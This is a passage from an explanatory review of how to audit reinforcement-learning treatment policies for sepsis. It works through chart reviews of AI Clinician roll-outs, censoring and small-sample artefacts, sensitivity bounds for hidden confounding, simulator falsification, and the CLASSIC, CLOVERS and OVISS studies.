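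2. List the diagnoses and the date of each. A tumour that doctors found on day three may explain the patient's condition on day one, but it could not have guided their treatment that day.
3. Draw a timeline of treatment. Include treatments that the policy does not control, such as surgery, drainage and diuretics (drugs that make the body shed fluid), and mark where the policy would first have done something different.
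4. Look for any decision to limit treatment, and note who made it and when.
5. Establish why the patient recovered or died, as far as the notes allow.
6. Compare the predicted course with these facts. Could the recommended treatment have acted on the cause of the illness? Does the simulated patient respond at a realistic speed, stay for a realistic time and leave in a fit condition?

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the AI Clinician Explorer, a tool that displays the clinical courses of past patients beside the AI Clinician's recommendations.

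In these plots, a roll-out moves between groups of patients, and its blood pressure at each step is the median for the whole group. Ji and colleagues therefore drew each real patient's course twice, once with the actual measurements and once with the medians of the groups the patient passed through. If the two lines differ, the grouping has lost some detail. Only the line of medians is directly comparable with the roll-outs.

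### A woman recovering from heart surgery

The first patient came to hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath. An earlier visit had revealed coronary artery disease, so surgeons performed a bypass operation, and she went to intensive care the same day. About eight hours into her stay, doctors started fluid and a vasopressor. At around 12 hours, signs of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) appeared in the radiology notes. By 20 hours, her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced both treatments.

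She came off sedation within the first day, woke with normal brain function and breathed without the tube. Her doctors gave her beta blockers to protect her heart and diuretics to return her to her pre-surgery weight. She moved to an ordinary ward the day after the operation and went home on the fifth day, with no fluid left in her lungs.

The roll-outs began at 20 hours, when her measurements were mostly normal. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min. The doctors' most common choice for patients in her state, made about a quarter of the time, was 30 mL and no vasopressor. Ji and colleagues concluded that restarting these treatments would probably have increased her risk of pulmonary oedema. A reviewer can reach that conclusion from the notes without the model's prediction of what would happen next.

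The roll-outs also looked implausible. In two of the five, the patient left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, and in most of the five she was still on the drug when she left. Doctors normally wean a patient off a vasopressor and watch her for a while before moving her.

In the roll-outs, her blood pressure also barely changed at the step after a dose. A vasopressor takes effect within half an hour, and in the real record her pressure had risen by the step after the first dose. In one roll-out, the dose reached 0.675 µg/kg/min, five times the initial recommendation, between 32 and 36 hours, but her pressure did not rise until 40 to 44 hours.

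Ji and colleagues suspected that the model had not captured the drug's effect, though they did not test this across the dataset. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) give a possible reason in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*. In their preliminary experiments, including doctors' actions did not significantly improve predictions of how sepsis severity would change. They suggest that doctors may treat similar patients too uniformly for the data to reveal what the treatments do. The four-hour steps may also hide part of the response, since a drug that works in half an hour can raise blood pressure before the step ends.

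Her record also had a 20-hour gap between two consecutive steps, although all the others were four hours apart. A model with fixed steps treats such a gap as four hours, so 20 hours of recovery can look like the result of a single four-hour dose.

### A man with lung cancer

The second patient came to hospital after a collapse. Doctors suspected a heart attack and took him straight for cardiac catheterisation, which ruled it out. Scans showed a lot of fluid around his right lung and a large mass in its lower lobe. The mass proved to be stage IIIA lung cancer, meaning it had spread to nearby lymph nodes but not to other organs. The doctors thought the tumour had caused both the collapse and a pneumonia behind the blocked airway.

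They drained more than a litre of fluid from his chest through a tube, and his condition improved quickly. In intensive care he received antibiotics and vasopressors, and the doctors began to reduce the vasopressors 44 hours into the recorded window. The tumour remained, and twelve days after the window ended, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, partly because of the harm that chemotherapy would do. He died soon afterwards of respiratory failure. The cause recorded in his notes was a combination of cancer, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways.

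In all five roll-outs he was alive at 90 days. Two ended after four hours and a third after 12, although the average intensive care stay is 3.3 days. The policy gave him restricted amounts of fluid and vasopressors. Ji and colleagues judged that this could not have helped him much, and that he could have survived only with aggressive chemotherapy, careful support of his circulation and antibiotics.

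This makes the prediction not credible in his case, but it does not prove that the model was wrong about his starting state. Most patients with similar measurements do not have lung cancer, and the model may have predicted their survival correctly. The chart does show that the state left out the fact that largely determined his outcome.

The table lists what the notes added to the measurements in the model's state.

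| Patient | In the model's state | From the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Woman after surgery | Vital signs, blood tests, ventilator settings, fluid balance, earlier treatment | Bypass surgery, signs of fluid in the lungs, beta blockers, diuretics and the aim of removing fluid |
| Man with cancer | The same kinds of measurement | Catheterisation result, tumour and its stage, cause of the pneumonia, chest drain, COPD, decision for comfort care |

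Some of these facts may be coded elsewhere in a hospital database, which would make them easier to add. A drug order can identify a diuretic, for instance, but the reasons for choosing comfort care will usually be in the notes. The original AI Clinician paper listed 48 variables, including the Elixhauser index, which summarises a patient's chronic illnesses. The released code used 47 and omitted that index, so the rebuilt model lacked even a rough measure of the man's other diseases.

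### Stays that end too early

Ji and colleagues first asked whether the early endings came from the policy or from the model, rather than treating two odd cases as proof of a fault. They simulated stays under the doctors' own policy. Because the model and that policy came from the same records, the simulated stays should have had roughly the same lengths as the real ones.

Short stays were more common in the simulation than in the real data, and the number of simulated stays fell steadily as length increased. The lengths of real stays followed a bell-shaped distribution, plus a large group that reached the 20-step limit.

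This happened partly because of how the AI Clinician's code handles that limit. It cuts off longer records after 20 steps, or 80 hours, then adds a final transition to survival or death, depending on whether the patient was alive at 90 days. Cutting off a record before the stay has ended is called censoring. In the processed data, a patient who is still on a ventilator at 80 hours and eventually recovers appears to go directly from being on the ventilator to survival.

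An invented example shows how this produces early endings. Suppose 100 patients remain in the same state for 20 steps, and the code then cuts off all their records. The data contain 2,000 transitions from this state, of which 100 lead to a final outcome. The state does not include the number of steps so far, so the model gives a patient a 5 percent chance of finishing at every step. In the simulation, 23 percent of stays end within five steps and 62 percent end before the 20th, although no stay in the data ends that early.

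If the simulation has no limit, its average stay is still 1/0.05, or 20 steps, exactly as in the data. Komorowski and colleagues defended their transition model by showing that simulated and real stays had nearly the same average length. Ji and colleagues point out that such a comparison can miss a large difference in the distribution.

They also compared the chance of a record ending at each step in the model and in the real data. In the real data, every remaining record ends at the 20th step. The model could not reproduce this jump, and it matched the overall number of endings by overestimating the chance of an ending at earlier steps. This is strong evidence of a fault in the transition model, because the comparison did not involve the learned policy.

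The man lived for at least 12 days after his window closed, and his doctors had been reducing his vasopressors. But the added transition takes him directly from his last recorded step to death. The algorithm therefore treats a death from cancer almost two weeks later as the immediate result of that step's treatment.

### Discharge on a vasopressor

The next question was how often patients actually left while receiving a vasopressor. In the table, "large" doses are those in the upper half of all non-zero doses.

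| Group | Any vasopressor in the last step | Large dose in the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 8,271 training stays that ended in discharge and survival | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 1,714 censored training stays of patients who survived to 90 days | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Roll-outs that ended in discharge and survival | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Even the 4.9 percent may be too high. The action for each four-hour step is the highest vasopressor dose given during that step. If a patient received the drug for only the first 20 minutes of a step and left three hours later, the data would still show a discharge on a vasopressor.

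Censoring adds more of these cases, because some patients were still receiving the drug when the code cut off their records. But these added cases are too few to explain the gap on their own, since fewer than 6 percent of real stays ended on a vasopressor even with both groups combined. Ji and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learned from the few apparent discharges on a vasopressor and then favoured treatments that led to them.

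The comparison also doesn't show whether the excess vasopressor use at the end of simulated stays comes from the learned policy or the transition model. The real stays followed the doctors' policy, while the simulated ones followed the learned policy, which gives vasopressors more often. Simulating the doctors' policy would separate the two causes, as it did for length of stay. If about 5 percent of those simulated stays ended on a vasopressor, the excess would come mainly from the learned policy's choices. A much higher percentage would suggest that the transition model causes much of the excess.

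### Six survivors out of six

The recommendation for the woman after surgery depended on only six patients. All six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92 percent) who received the most common treatment.

The first figure is far less certain. If the true survival rate is p, the chance that all six patients survive is p⁶. Setting this to 2.5 percent gives the lower end of the usual 95 percent confidence interval:

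p = 0.025^(1/6) = 0.54.

The result is compatible with a true survival rate as low as 54 percent. For the common treatment, the interval runs from about 87 to 95 percent. The rare treatment could therefore be much worse, and the records cannot show that it is better.

| True survival rate | Chance that six out of six survive |
|---|---|
| 54% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

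A treatment with a true survival rate of 90 percent looks perfect in six patients more than half the time. This matters because the algorithm compares many treatments and keeps the one with the best results. Suppose a state has one common treatment with a true survival rate of 92 percent and four rare ones with a rate of 90 percent, each given to six patients. The chance that at least one rare treatment has a perfect record is

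1 − (1 − 0.53)⁴ = 0.95.

The common treatment has almost no chance of a perfect record over 161 patients. A policy that picks the treatment with the best record would therefore choose a worse one about 95 percent of the time. Across hundreds of states, the policy would include many treatments that looked best only by chance. The AI Clinician's algorithm ranks treatments by the values of the patients' next states instead of counting survivors directly, but a sample of only six next states can lead to the same error.

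Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states where doctors had followed the policy least often. Doctors had given the policy's recommended treatment an average of 6.4 times per state, just above the minimum of five that the AI Clinician's code required. They had given their most common treatment an average of 154.5 times. In 99 of these states, the most common treatment included no vasopressor. The policy recommended one in 87 of those 99, including a large dose in 49.

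Choosing at random from the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations would give similar figures. Twenty of the combinations include a vasopressor and ten include a large dose, so random choice would recommend a vasopressor in 80% of states and a large dose in 40%. The comparison is rough because the code excludes combinations with too few observations, which differ from state to state. The similarity is consistent with chance having produced many of the recommendations, but vasopressors could still have a real benefit in some of these states. Ji and colleagues say only that the high doses "may be linked" to small samples.

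Researchers could further test whether a recommendation depends on luck by relearning the policy from many random resamples of the patients. If it does, the recommendation should change often between resamples.

### Missing variables and wrong goals

The notes also gave reason to suspect that the state lacked important facts and that the reward was wrong for patients like the man, whose doctors may have been aiming to keep him comfortable. Ji and colleagues did not test either suspicion on the dataset.

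Missing information about severity can bias a policy across thousands of patients. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that confounding by severity had biased their learned policies against aggressive treatment. A policy with this bias can also recommend the high vasopressor doses that Ji and colleagues found, because the two faults can arise in different patients. Confounding makes aggressive treatment look bad among the sickest patients. Few mildly ill patients are treated aggressively, so a handful of lucky survivors can make the treatment look good in that group.

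Researchers can test whether a missing variable matters by adding it to the state, relearning the policy and checking whether the recommendations change. For the woman, they could add recent heart surgery and see whether the policy still recommended a vasopressor. If the variable appears only in the notes, they first have to extract it for enough patients to relearn the policy. Tests that use only the recorded variables can't reveal what is missing, as with the hidden glucose in the sepsis simulator.

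A decision to switch to comfort care can distort what the algorithm learns in two ways. If the decision comes after the recorded window, the patient's death counts against the earlier treatment, as it did for the man. If it comes within the window, doctors may stop a vasopressor while the patient is still very ill, and the data record this as a choice of dose.

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) looked for signs that policies had learned to copy such withdrawals. They trained two policies, MedDT and HCT-RL, on MIMIC-III. MedDT learned to imitate the doctors' doses from the patient's measurements, earlier doses and outcomes. HCT-RL was not given earlier doses, and it combined imitation with an estimate of each treatment's value.

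They then replaced every patient's lactate with 15 values in turn, from low to extremely high, and left the other measurements unchanged. They expected doses to rise with lactate because guidelines call for using it to guide treatment. HCT-RL's overall treatment intensity rose by about 10 percent, but MedDT's fell by about 15 percent at moderate to high lactate before partly recovering.

In another test, the researchers lowered blood pressure either alone or while raising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL increased the vasopressor dose more steeply when all three worsened, while MedDT responded almost identically in both cases. However, MedDT looked better on the usual measures. It predicted the doctors' doses more accurately, and its estimated value was 65.3, compared with 63.4 for HCT-RL.

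Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's falling doses to comfort care, but they did not read charts to confirm this. The lactate test also combined fluid and vasopressor doses into a single number, so part of the fall could come from doctors limiting fluid in very ill patients to protect their lungs. To settle the matter, clinicians could read the notes of patients whose doses fell while their lactate was high and mark those who had moved to comfort care. Researchers could then retrain the policy without these patients. If comfort care is the cause, the fall should shrink or disappear.

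### Errors in timing and recording

Grouping data into fixed time steps can reverse the order of events. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 9:00 and a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:15. To avoid using measurements taken after the treatment, many researchers describe the patient using the previous step, here 4:00 to 8:00, and take the action from 8:00 to 12:00. In the processed data, the doctor appears to give a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure before the pressure falls, so the algorithm may learn that the drug lowers blood pressure.

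*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured how often this happens with insulin. The study used MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital, and found each case where a glucose measurement preceded a change in the insulin dose. When both fell within the same step, grouping reversed their apparent order in more than 70 percent of cases. Longer steps made the problem worse. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

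They used 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator to test whether this harms a policy. They trained three algorithms on the original irregular records and on versions grouped into regular steps. With four-hour steps, every policy did worse than the simulated care that had produced the data, and results were up to 60 percent worse than with the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation on the grouped data did not reveal this, and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

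The simulated decisions came at random intervals unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the effect in sepsis could be quite different. Researchers can still apply the same check directly by comparing the original time stamps with the order of events after grouping. They should also check how a study pairs states with actions. Sun and Tang, for example, pair the measurements from one step with the treatment in the next. This keeps later measurements out of the state, but shorter steps do not entirely remove the risk of reversed events.

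Some errors are already in the record. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that an "action" may be an order for a treatment rather than its delivery. If a nurse gave the drug an hour after the order, or never gave it, the algorithm learns from a treatment that did not happen as recorded. A reviewer can compare the order with the drug administration record and the nursing notes.

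The intensive care doctor who worked with Gottesman and colleagues identified a blood pressure reading that was probably false and a time stamp that was probably wrong. He used plots of treatment, blood pressure, urine output and consciousness before and after each event. The plots were enough to raise suspicion, but a note about a faulty monitor or a delayed infusion would have been better evidence.

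### What the chart reviews support

Ji and colleagues say their main aim was to show qualitatively that reading charts helps researchers find faults in a study's design, and the later tests support this. Two charts selected for extreme predictions cannot show how common the errors are. The tests also covered only one reconstruction of one policy. The reconstruction followed the released code, which used a longer window than the published paper described, so some numbers might differ for the original policy.

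Later reviews of individual cases have often relied on plotted measurements. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, discuss three patients with low blood pressure for whom their policy and the doctors disagreed. The first patient was treated for a fall in pressure despite normal lactate, and the team thought the patient might have tolerated the low pressure without treatment. The other two had probably just received sedation for a breathing tube, which often lowers blood pressure. One had raised lactate and received only a vasopressor, and the team thought fluid might have helped as well. The other had normal lactate and received both a vasopressor and fluid. A procedure note could confirm whether sedation caused the fall, and the notes might also show why one doctor gave fluid and the other did not.

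The table lists the errors that a chart review may uncover. One sign can have more than one cause, so reviewers may need to run several of the tests. For example, a predicted discharge while the patient is still on a vasopressor may come from coarse time steps, censoring or the policy's own choices.

| Type of error | Sign in the chart | Test on the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | A diagnosis, operation or drug explains the treatment or outcome but is absent from the state | Add the variable, relearn the policy and see whether its recommendations change |
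| Wrong goal | Doctors reduced treatment, or the patient died, after a decision for comfort care | Identify such patients, leave them out and relearn the policy |
| Coarse time steps | A treatment came after the event that prompted it, but the processed data show the reverse; or a brief dose fills a whole step | Compare the original time stamps with the processed order, and repeat the analysis with shorter steps |
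| Censoring | The stay continued long after the last recorded step | Simulate recorded care and compare the full distribution of stay lengths with the data |
| Sparse data | Nothing in the chart explains an unusual recommendation | Count the patients behind each recommendation, and relearn the policy from resampled patients |
| Recording error | A value or time conflicts with nearby readings, the notes or the treatment | Search for similar conflicts, check them against a second source and recalculate with corrected records |

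## Testing whether a disagreement is a real improvement

A policy that improves on current care must differ from it somewhere, so when the policy disagrees with doctors, it may be wrong or it may recommend a treatment they should have given. Chart review catches many of the mistakes, but even when reviewers find nothing wrong with a recommendation, that does not show that the patient would have done better on it.

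### Why a chart can refute but seldom confirm

The tumour recorded in the chart was enough on its own to refute the model's prediction that the man with lung cancer would survive. To confirm such a prediction, a reviewer would have to know how the patient would have fared on a treatment he never received.

In an invented case, a woman with septic shock had a mean arterial pressure near 52 mm Hg for six hours while her doctors gave only fluid. The policy recommended norepinephrine from the start. Her kidneys failed, and she died on day four. Her notes contain no other fatal disease, no decision for comfort care and no reason to withhold the drug. A reviewer could reasonably call the recommendation good care, but could not tell from her notes whether early norepinephrine would have saved her, since some patients die despite it.

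A reviewer can learn more from a chart if the patient later received the treatment the policy recommended. Suppose her blood pressure rose each time a nurse started the infusion and fell each time it ran out. Then the drug clearly raised her blood pressure, although it might not have saved her life.

A favourable review also deserves less weight when real improvements are rare. In this illustrative table, 50 of 1,000 flagged disagreements are real improvements. Reviewers pass 80 percent of these and 20 percent of the rest.

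| | Real improvements | Other disagreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Passed by reviewers | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Of the 230 cases that pass review, 40, or about 17 percent, are real improvements. That is more than triple the share before review. A second test with the same accuracy would raise the share to 46 percent, and a third to 77 percent, if the tests' errors were independent. Errors in analyses of the same records often aren't independent, because a hidden confounder that makes a treatment look good in one analysis may do so in all of them.

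### Support, stability and mechanism

A recommendation needs to be based on enough similar patients who received the treatment. The recommendation for the woman recovering from heart surgery was based on six. If a treatment raises survival from 80 to 90 percent, researchers need about 200 patients on each treatment for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a rise from 92 to 95 percent, they need about 1,050 on each. These numbers assume that patients are randomly assigned to treatments, and studies that use hospital records usually need more patients.

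A single state in a model rarely contains hundreds of patients on an unusual treatment, so an auditor can instead turn the case into a general claim and test it on every patient it covers. One such claim is that patients in early septic shock do better if norepinephrine starts before the second litre of fluid.

The recommendation should also stay the same after retraining on resampled patients, with different random starting points and step lengths. This guards against chance results but not against bias, because more data make a confounded estimate more stable without making it less biased.

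A plausible mechanism is most useful when it predicts something reviewers can measure before the final outcome. If early norepinephrine protects the kidneys by raising blood pressure, pressure should rise within half an hour and urine output should improve over the following hours. Reviewers can look for both changes in patients who received the drug. A mechanism without such a prediction is weak support, since doctors can think of a reason for almost any treatment.

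A disagreement is also weaker evidence of an improvement if a known bias would produce it. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, learned a policy from 3,051 intensive care admissions in Amsterdam. In the test data, the policy recommended no steroids on 62 percent of patient-days, while doctors gave none on 52 percent. The researchers had expected a bias in this direction because doctors tended to give steroids to sicker patients, who had worse outcomes. The difference is therefore poor evidence that patients would do better with fewer steroids.

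Replication in another hospital can expose local peculiarities, such as one ward's charting habits. It protects less against confounding by severity, because doctors in most hospitals treat sicker patients more aggressively. Catling and colleagues found retrospective validation on outside data in only three of the 26 reinforcement learning studies they reviewed. The AI Clinician's finding about patients given too little fluid did not recur in its second database.

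### How much hidden confounding it would take

Researchers cannot prove that the records contain every confounder, but they can calculate how strong a hidden one would have to be to overturn a result. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, do this for sequences of treatments. They limit the confounder's influence on treatment with a number, Γ. Take two patients with the same record h, one with hidden factor u and the other with u′. For any two treatments a and a′,

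[π_b(a | h, u) / π_b(a′ | h, u)] ÷ [π_b(a | h, u′) / π_b(a′ | h, u′)] ≤ Γ,

where π_b is the probability that the doctors choose a treatment. If Γ is 1, the hidden factor has no influence on the choice. If Γ is 2, it can at most double the odds of one treatment over another, for example by moving a probability from 41 to 59 percent.

Even this much confounding can ruin an estimate if it affects every decision. In an example from the paper, the treatment has no effect. Half the patients have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome, and the rest all have a bad outcome. At each step, doctors are somewhat more likely to treat patients with the trait. The table gives the results for Γ = 2, with survival as the good outcome.

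| Steps | Apparent survival if always treated | Apparent survival if never treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 3 | 74% | 26% |
| 6 | 89% | 11% |
| 13 | 99% | 1% |

After 13 steps, a useless treatment appears to save nearly everyone, and more records would not correct the error.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases where a hidden factor affects only one decision. In their example, that decision is the first dose of antibiotics. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay both the diagnosis of sepsis and the antibiotics, but the researchers assume that the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

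An illustrative calculation shows how the limit works for one decision. Among patients with the same record, half received a drug and 80 percent of them survived. Of the untreated half, 60 percent survived, so overall survival was 70 percent. If there is no hidden confounding, 80 percent of the untreated patients would also have survived on the drug. If Γ is 2, their odds of survival on the drug could be half those of the treated patients. The odds then fall from 4 to 2, which means 67 percent survival. Treating everyone would give a survival rate of at least

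0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 67% = 73%.

This is still better than recorded care. The guaranteed advantage disappears at Γ = 2.7, where the untreated patients might have done no better on the drug than without it. The value of Γ at which a conclusion fails in this way is called the *design sensitivity*.

For a longer stay, the researchers multiply each patient's outcome by the importance weights for the decisions after the confounded one. They then fit a prediction f(h) to these weighted outcomes by minimising the average of

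½ × [Γ × (shortfall)² + (excess)²].

The shortfall is how far an outcome falls below the prediction, and the excess is how far it rises above. The heavier penalty on shortfalls pulls the prediction down, which gives a lower limit for patients who did not receive the treatment. In the example above, this procedure gives the same 67 percent.

A simpler bound divides every positive reward by Γ and multiplies every negative reward by Γ. With rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death, it would lower the drug's value in the example from 0.6 to 0, equivalent to 50 percent survival. This test is so pessimistic that a treatment with a real benefit would often fail it.

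Namkoong and colleagues compared the two bounds on Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, with stays of up to five steps. Two policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first step, and giving them was truly better. The simulated doctors' first decision was confounded at Γ = 5. The fitted bound still showed that antibiotics were better for Γ up to 5.6, while the simpler bound did so only up to 1.75.

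The assumption that only one decision is confounded suits antibiotics better than fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust throughout the stay according to what they see at the bedside. The method also needs patients whose treatment matched the policy, and the researchers found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps. Users of the method must also decide which values of Γ are plausible. They can ask doctors, and they can hide a measured variable, such as lactate, to see how much it changes the odds of treatment.

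### Falsifying a patient simulator

A digital twin is a simulator that predicts how something real, here a patient, would respond to different actions. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows that observational records can prove such a simulator wrong without assuming any limit on hidden confounding, but cannot certify it as right without further assumptions.

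The method builds on bounds published by the economist Charles Manski in 1990. Suppose a proportion p of similar patients received a treatment, with an average result ȳ, and the result can only lie between y_low and y_high. The average Q, if everyone had received the treatment, must satisfy

pȳ + (1 − p)y_low ≤ Q ≤ pȳ + (1 − p)y_high.

For example, 80 of 100 patients received a certain dose, and their mean arterial pressure an hour later averaged 70 mm Hg. If pressure on that dose can only be between 50 and 90, the average had all 100 patients received it must lie between 66 and 74. A simulator that predicts an average of 78 is wrong, however the doctors chose whom to treat. A prediction of 72 is within the possible range but could still be wrong.

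The bounds are of little use for rare treatments. For the woman after heart surgery, doctors gave the recommended treatment in only 6 of the 632 recorded cases in the same clinical state. All six patients survived, but without any assumption about confounding, the survival rate under that treatment could be anything from 1 to 100 percent.

For a sequence of treatments, Cornish and colleagues follow each patient until the recorded care departs from the sequence. They use the measurements taken up to then to select similar patients. This can narrow the bounds, because a treatment that is rare overall may be common among patients whose blood pressure has just fallen.

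Researchers tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, on 11,677 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The simulations covered the first four hours in intensive care in one-hour steps and used the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as the AI Clinician. The researchers used 5 percent of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 measurements, then tested them on the rest and corrected for the large number of tests.

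They found errors in 10 of the 14 measurements. For example, Pulse underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. They rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses about chloride but only 2 of 154 about systolic blood pressure. Pulse may still predict blood pressure poorly, because a test with wide bounds can miss a large error.

Directly comparing simulated and real patients can be misleading. In one pair of examples, the test proved the simulator wrong in the case where simulated bicarbonate was closer to the recorded values. In the other case the gap was larger, but confounding could have explained it.

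*An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) reports that researchers have also used Pulse to generate data for learning and comparing ventilator policies. An error in Pulse's simulated response to treatment could therefore carry over into a policy learned from that data.

The transition model used to generate a roll-out is also a patient simulator, so an auditor could test it the same way on patients whose records were not used to build it. If the predicted blood pressure after a recommended dose lies outside the bounds, the auditor can reject the prediction without identifying the confounders.

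### Less fluid and more vasopressor

A randomised trial balances hidden confounders between groups, apart from chance differences, so it can provide evidence that the records cannot. Two large trials have since tested strategies broadly similar to the AI Clinician's advice to give less fluid and more vasopressor. Meyhoff and colleagues published CLASSIC in 2022, and the PETAL Network, a group of American hospitals, published CLOVERS in 2023.

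| | CLASSIC | CLOVERS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,554 adults with septic shock in European intensive care units | 1,563 adults with sepsis and low blood pressure in American hospitals |
| Fluid before the trial | At least 1 litre | 1 to 3 litres |
| Comparison | Restricted or standard fluid during intensive care | Less fluid and earlier vasopressors, or more fluid and later vasopressors, for 24 hours |
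| Deaths by day 90 with less fluid | 42.3% | 14.0% (before discharge home) |
| Deaths by day 90 with more fluid | 42.1% | 14.9% (before discharge home) |
| Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 0.1 after adjustment (−4.7 to 4.9) | −0.9 (−4.4 to 2.6) |

Neither trial found that less fluid reduced deaths. Peake and colleagues note that the earlier evidence was too imprecise to rule out an important benefit or harm. That evidence still weighs against a very large average benefit. The AI Clinician's estimated value implied at least 8 fewer deaths per 100 patients, but the confidence interval in CLOVERS extends to only 4.4 fewer.

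Neither trial tested the AI Clinician. CLASSIC varied only the fluid, so it provides no direct evidence about giving more vasopressor. CLOVERS varied both treatments together, but doctors followed a general strategy rather than a dose computed for each patient's state. Patients in both trials had already received at least a litre of fluid, so neither trial examined the first litre, which is where the policy disagreed in the invented case of the man with pneumonia.

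An average can also hide opposite effects. Suppose restricted fluid lowers mortality by 5 percentage points in half of all patients and raises it by 5 points in the other half. A trial would find no overall difference, but a policy that could tell the two groups apart would lower mortality by 2.5 points compared with either fixed strategy. Researchers could look for this in existing trial data by computing the policy's recommendation for each patient at entry. If the policy can tell the groups apart, patients randomly assigned to less fluid should have done better than those assigned to more when the policy recommended less, and worse when it did not.

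### When to start vasopressin

A more specific disagreement concerns vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Doctors may add it when norepinephrine does not raise blood pressure enough, but guidelines give no firm threshold. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start vasopressin.

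The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients with septic shock at five Californian hospitals who were already receiving norepinephrine. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommended whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. They evaluated the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

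In the outside hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in far more patients, and usually at an earlier stage of illness.

| | Recorded care | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

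The researchers compared hours when the doctors' action matched the rule with hours when it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching care was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Weighted importance sampling also favoured the rule in the outside data, but in the smaller Californian validation group the confidence interval for that estimate ran from a large loss to a large gain.

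A match can mean that neither the doctors nor the rule started vasopressin, so the odds ratio does not directly measure the effect of starting it when the rule advises. The rule would have started the drug in 8,884 of the outside patients, but doctors started it in the same hour as the rule for only 338 patients. The records therefore contain few direct examples of the recommended timing.

The researchers made several checks for confounding. One was the E-value, the smallest association that a hidden confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to explain the whole result. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The inverse of 0.9 is R = 1.11, and

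E = R + √(R(R − 1)) = 1.46.

A factor that made matching care 1.46 times as likely, and death less likely by the same ratio, could therefore account for the result. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to bring the confidence interval to 1. Both ratios are plausible. The model did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it, for instance by draining an abscess, and both could affect treatment and survival.

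Other checks were more favourable. Care that matched the policy had no significant association with whether death fell in an odd- or even-numbered hour, which treatment should not affect. Following a rule to start vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began was not associated with lower mortality either. Three simple rules based on lactate, norepinephrine dose or persistent low blood pressure did worse than the doctors, so the method did not make every rule look better than actual care.

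The result was less stable when the researchers changed their modelling choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance with two-hour time steps and with equal weights for the parts of the reward. The weights matter because vasopressin allows doctors to reduce norepinephrine. If a lower norepinephrine dose earns a higher reward, starting vasopressin increases the reward even in patients whose survival does not change.

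Outside commentators have urged caution. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies, says the mortality benefit is larger than earlier evidence would suggest. It cites pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which the risk ratio for death was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). It also notes that subgroup analyses of an earlier trial, VASST, support the idea that timing and choice of patient matter. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* argues that the severity of shock matters more to the outcome than any fixed time limit.

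Kalimouttou and colleagues anticipate much of this, acknowledging that confounding may have affected the result and that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention from staff, which could itself improve survival. They defend the finding by pointing to its consistency across the outside datasets and to possible mechanisms, such as replacing a hormone that patients in septic shock often lack. They conclude that the rule needs randomised trials before it is used at the bedside.

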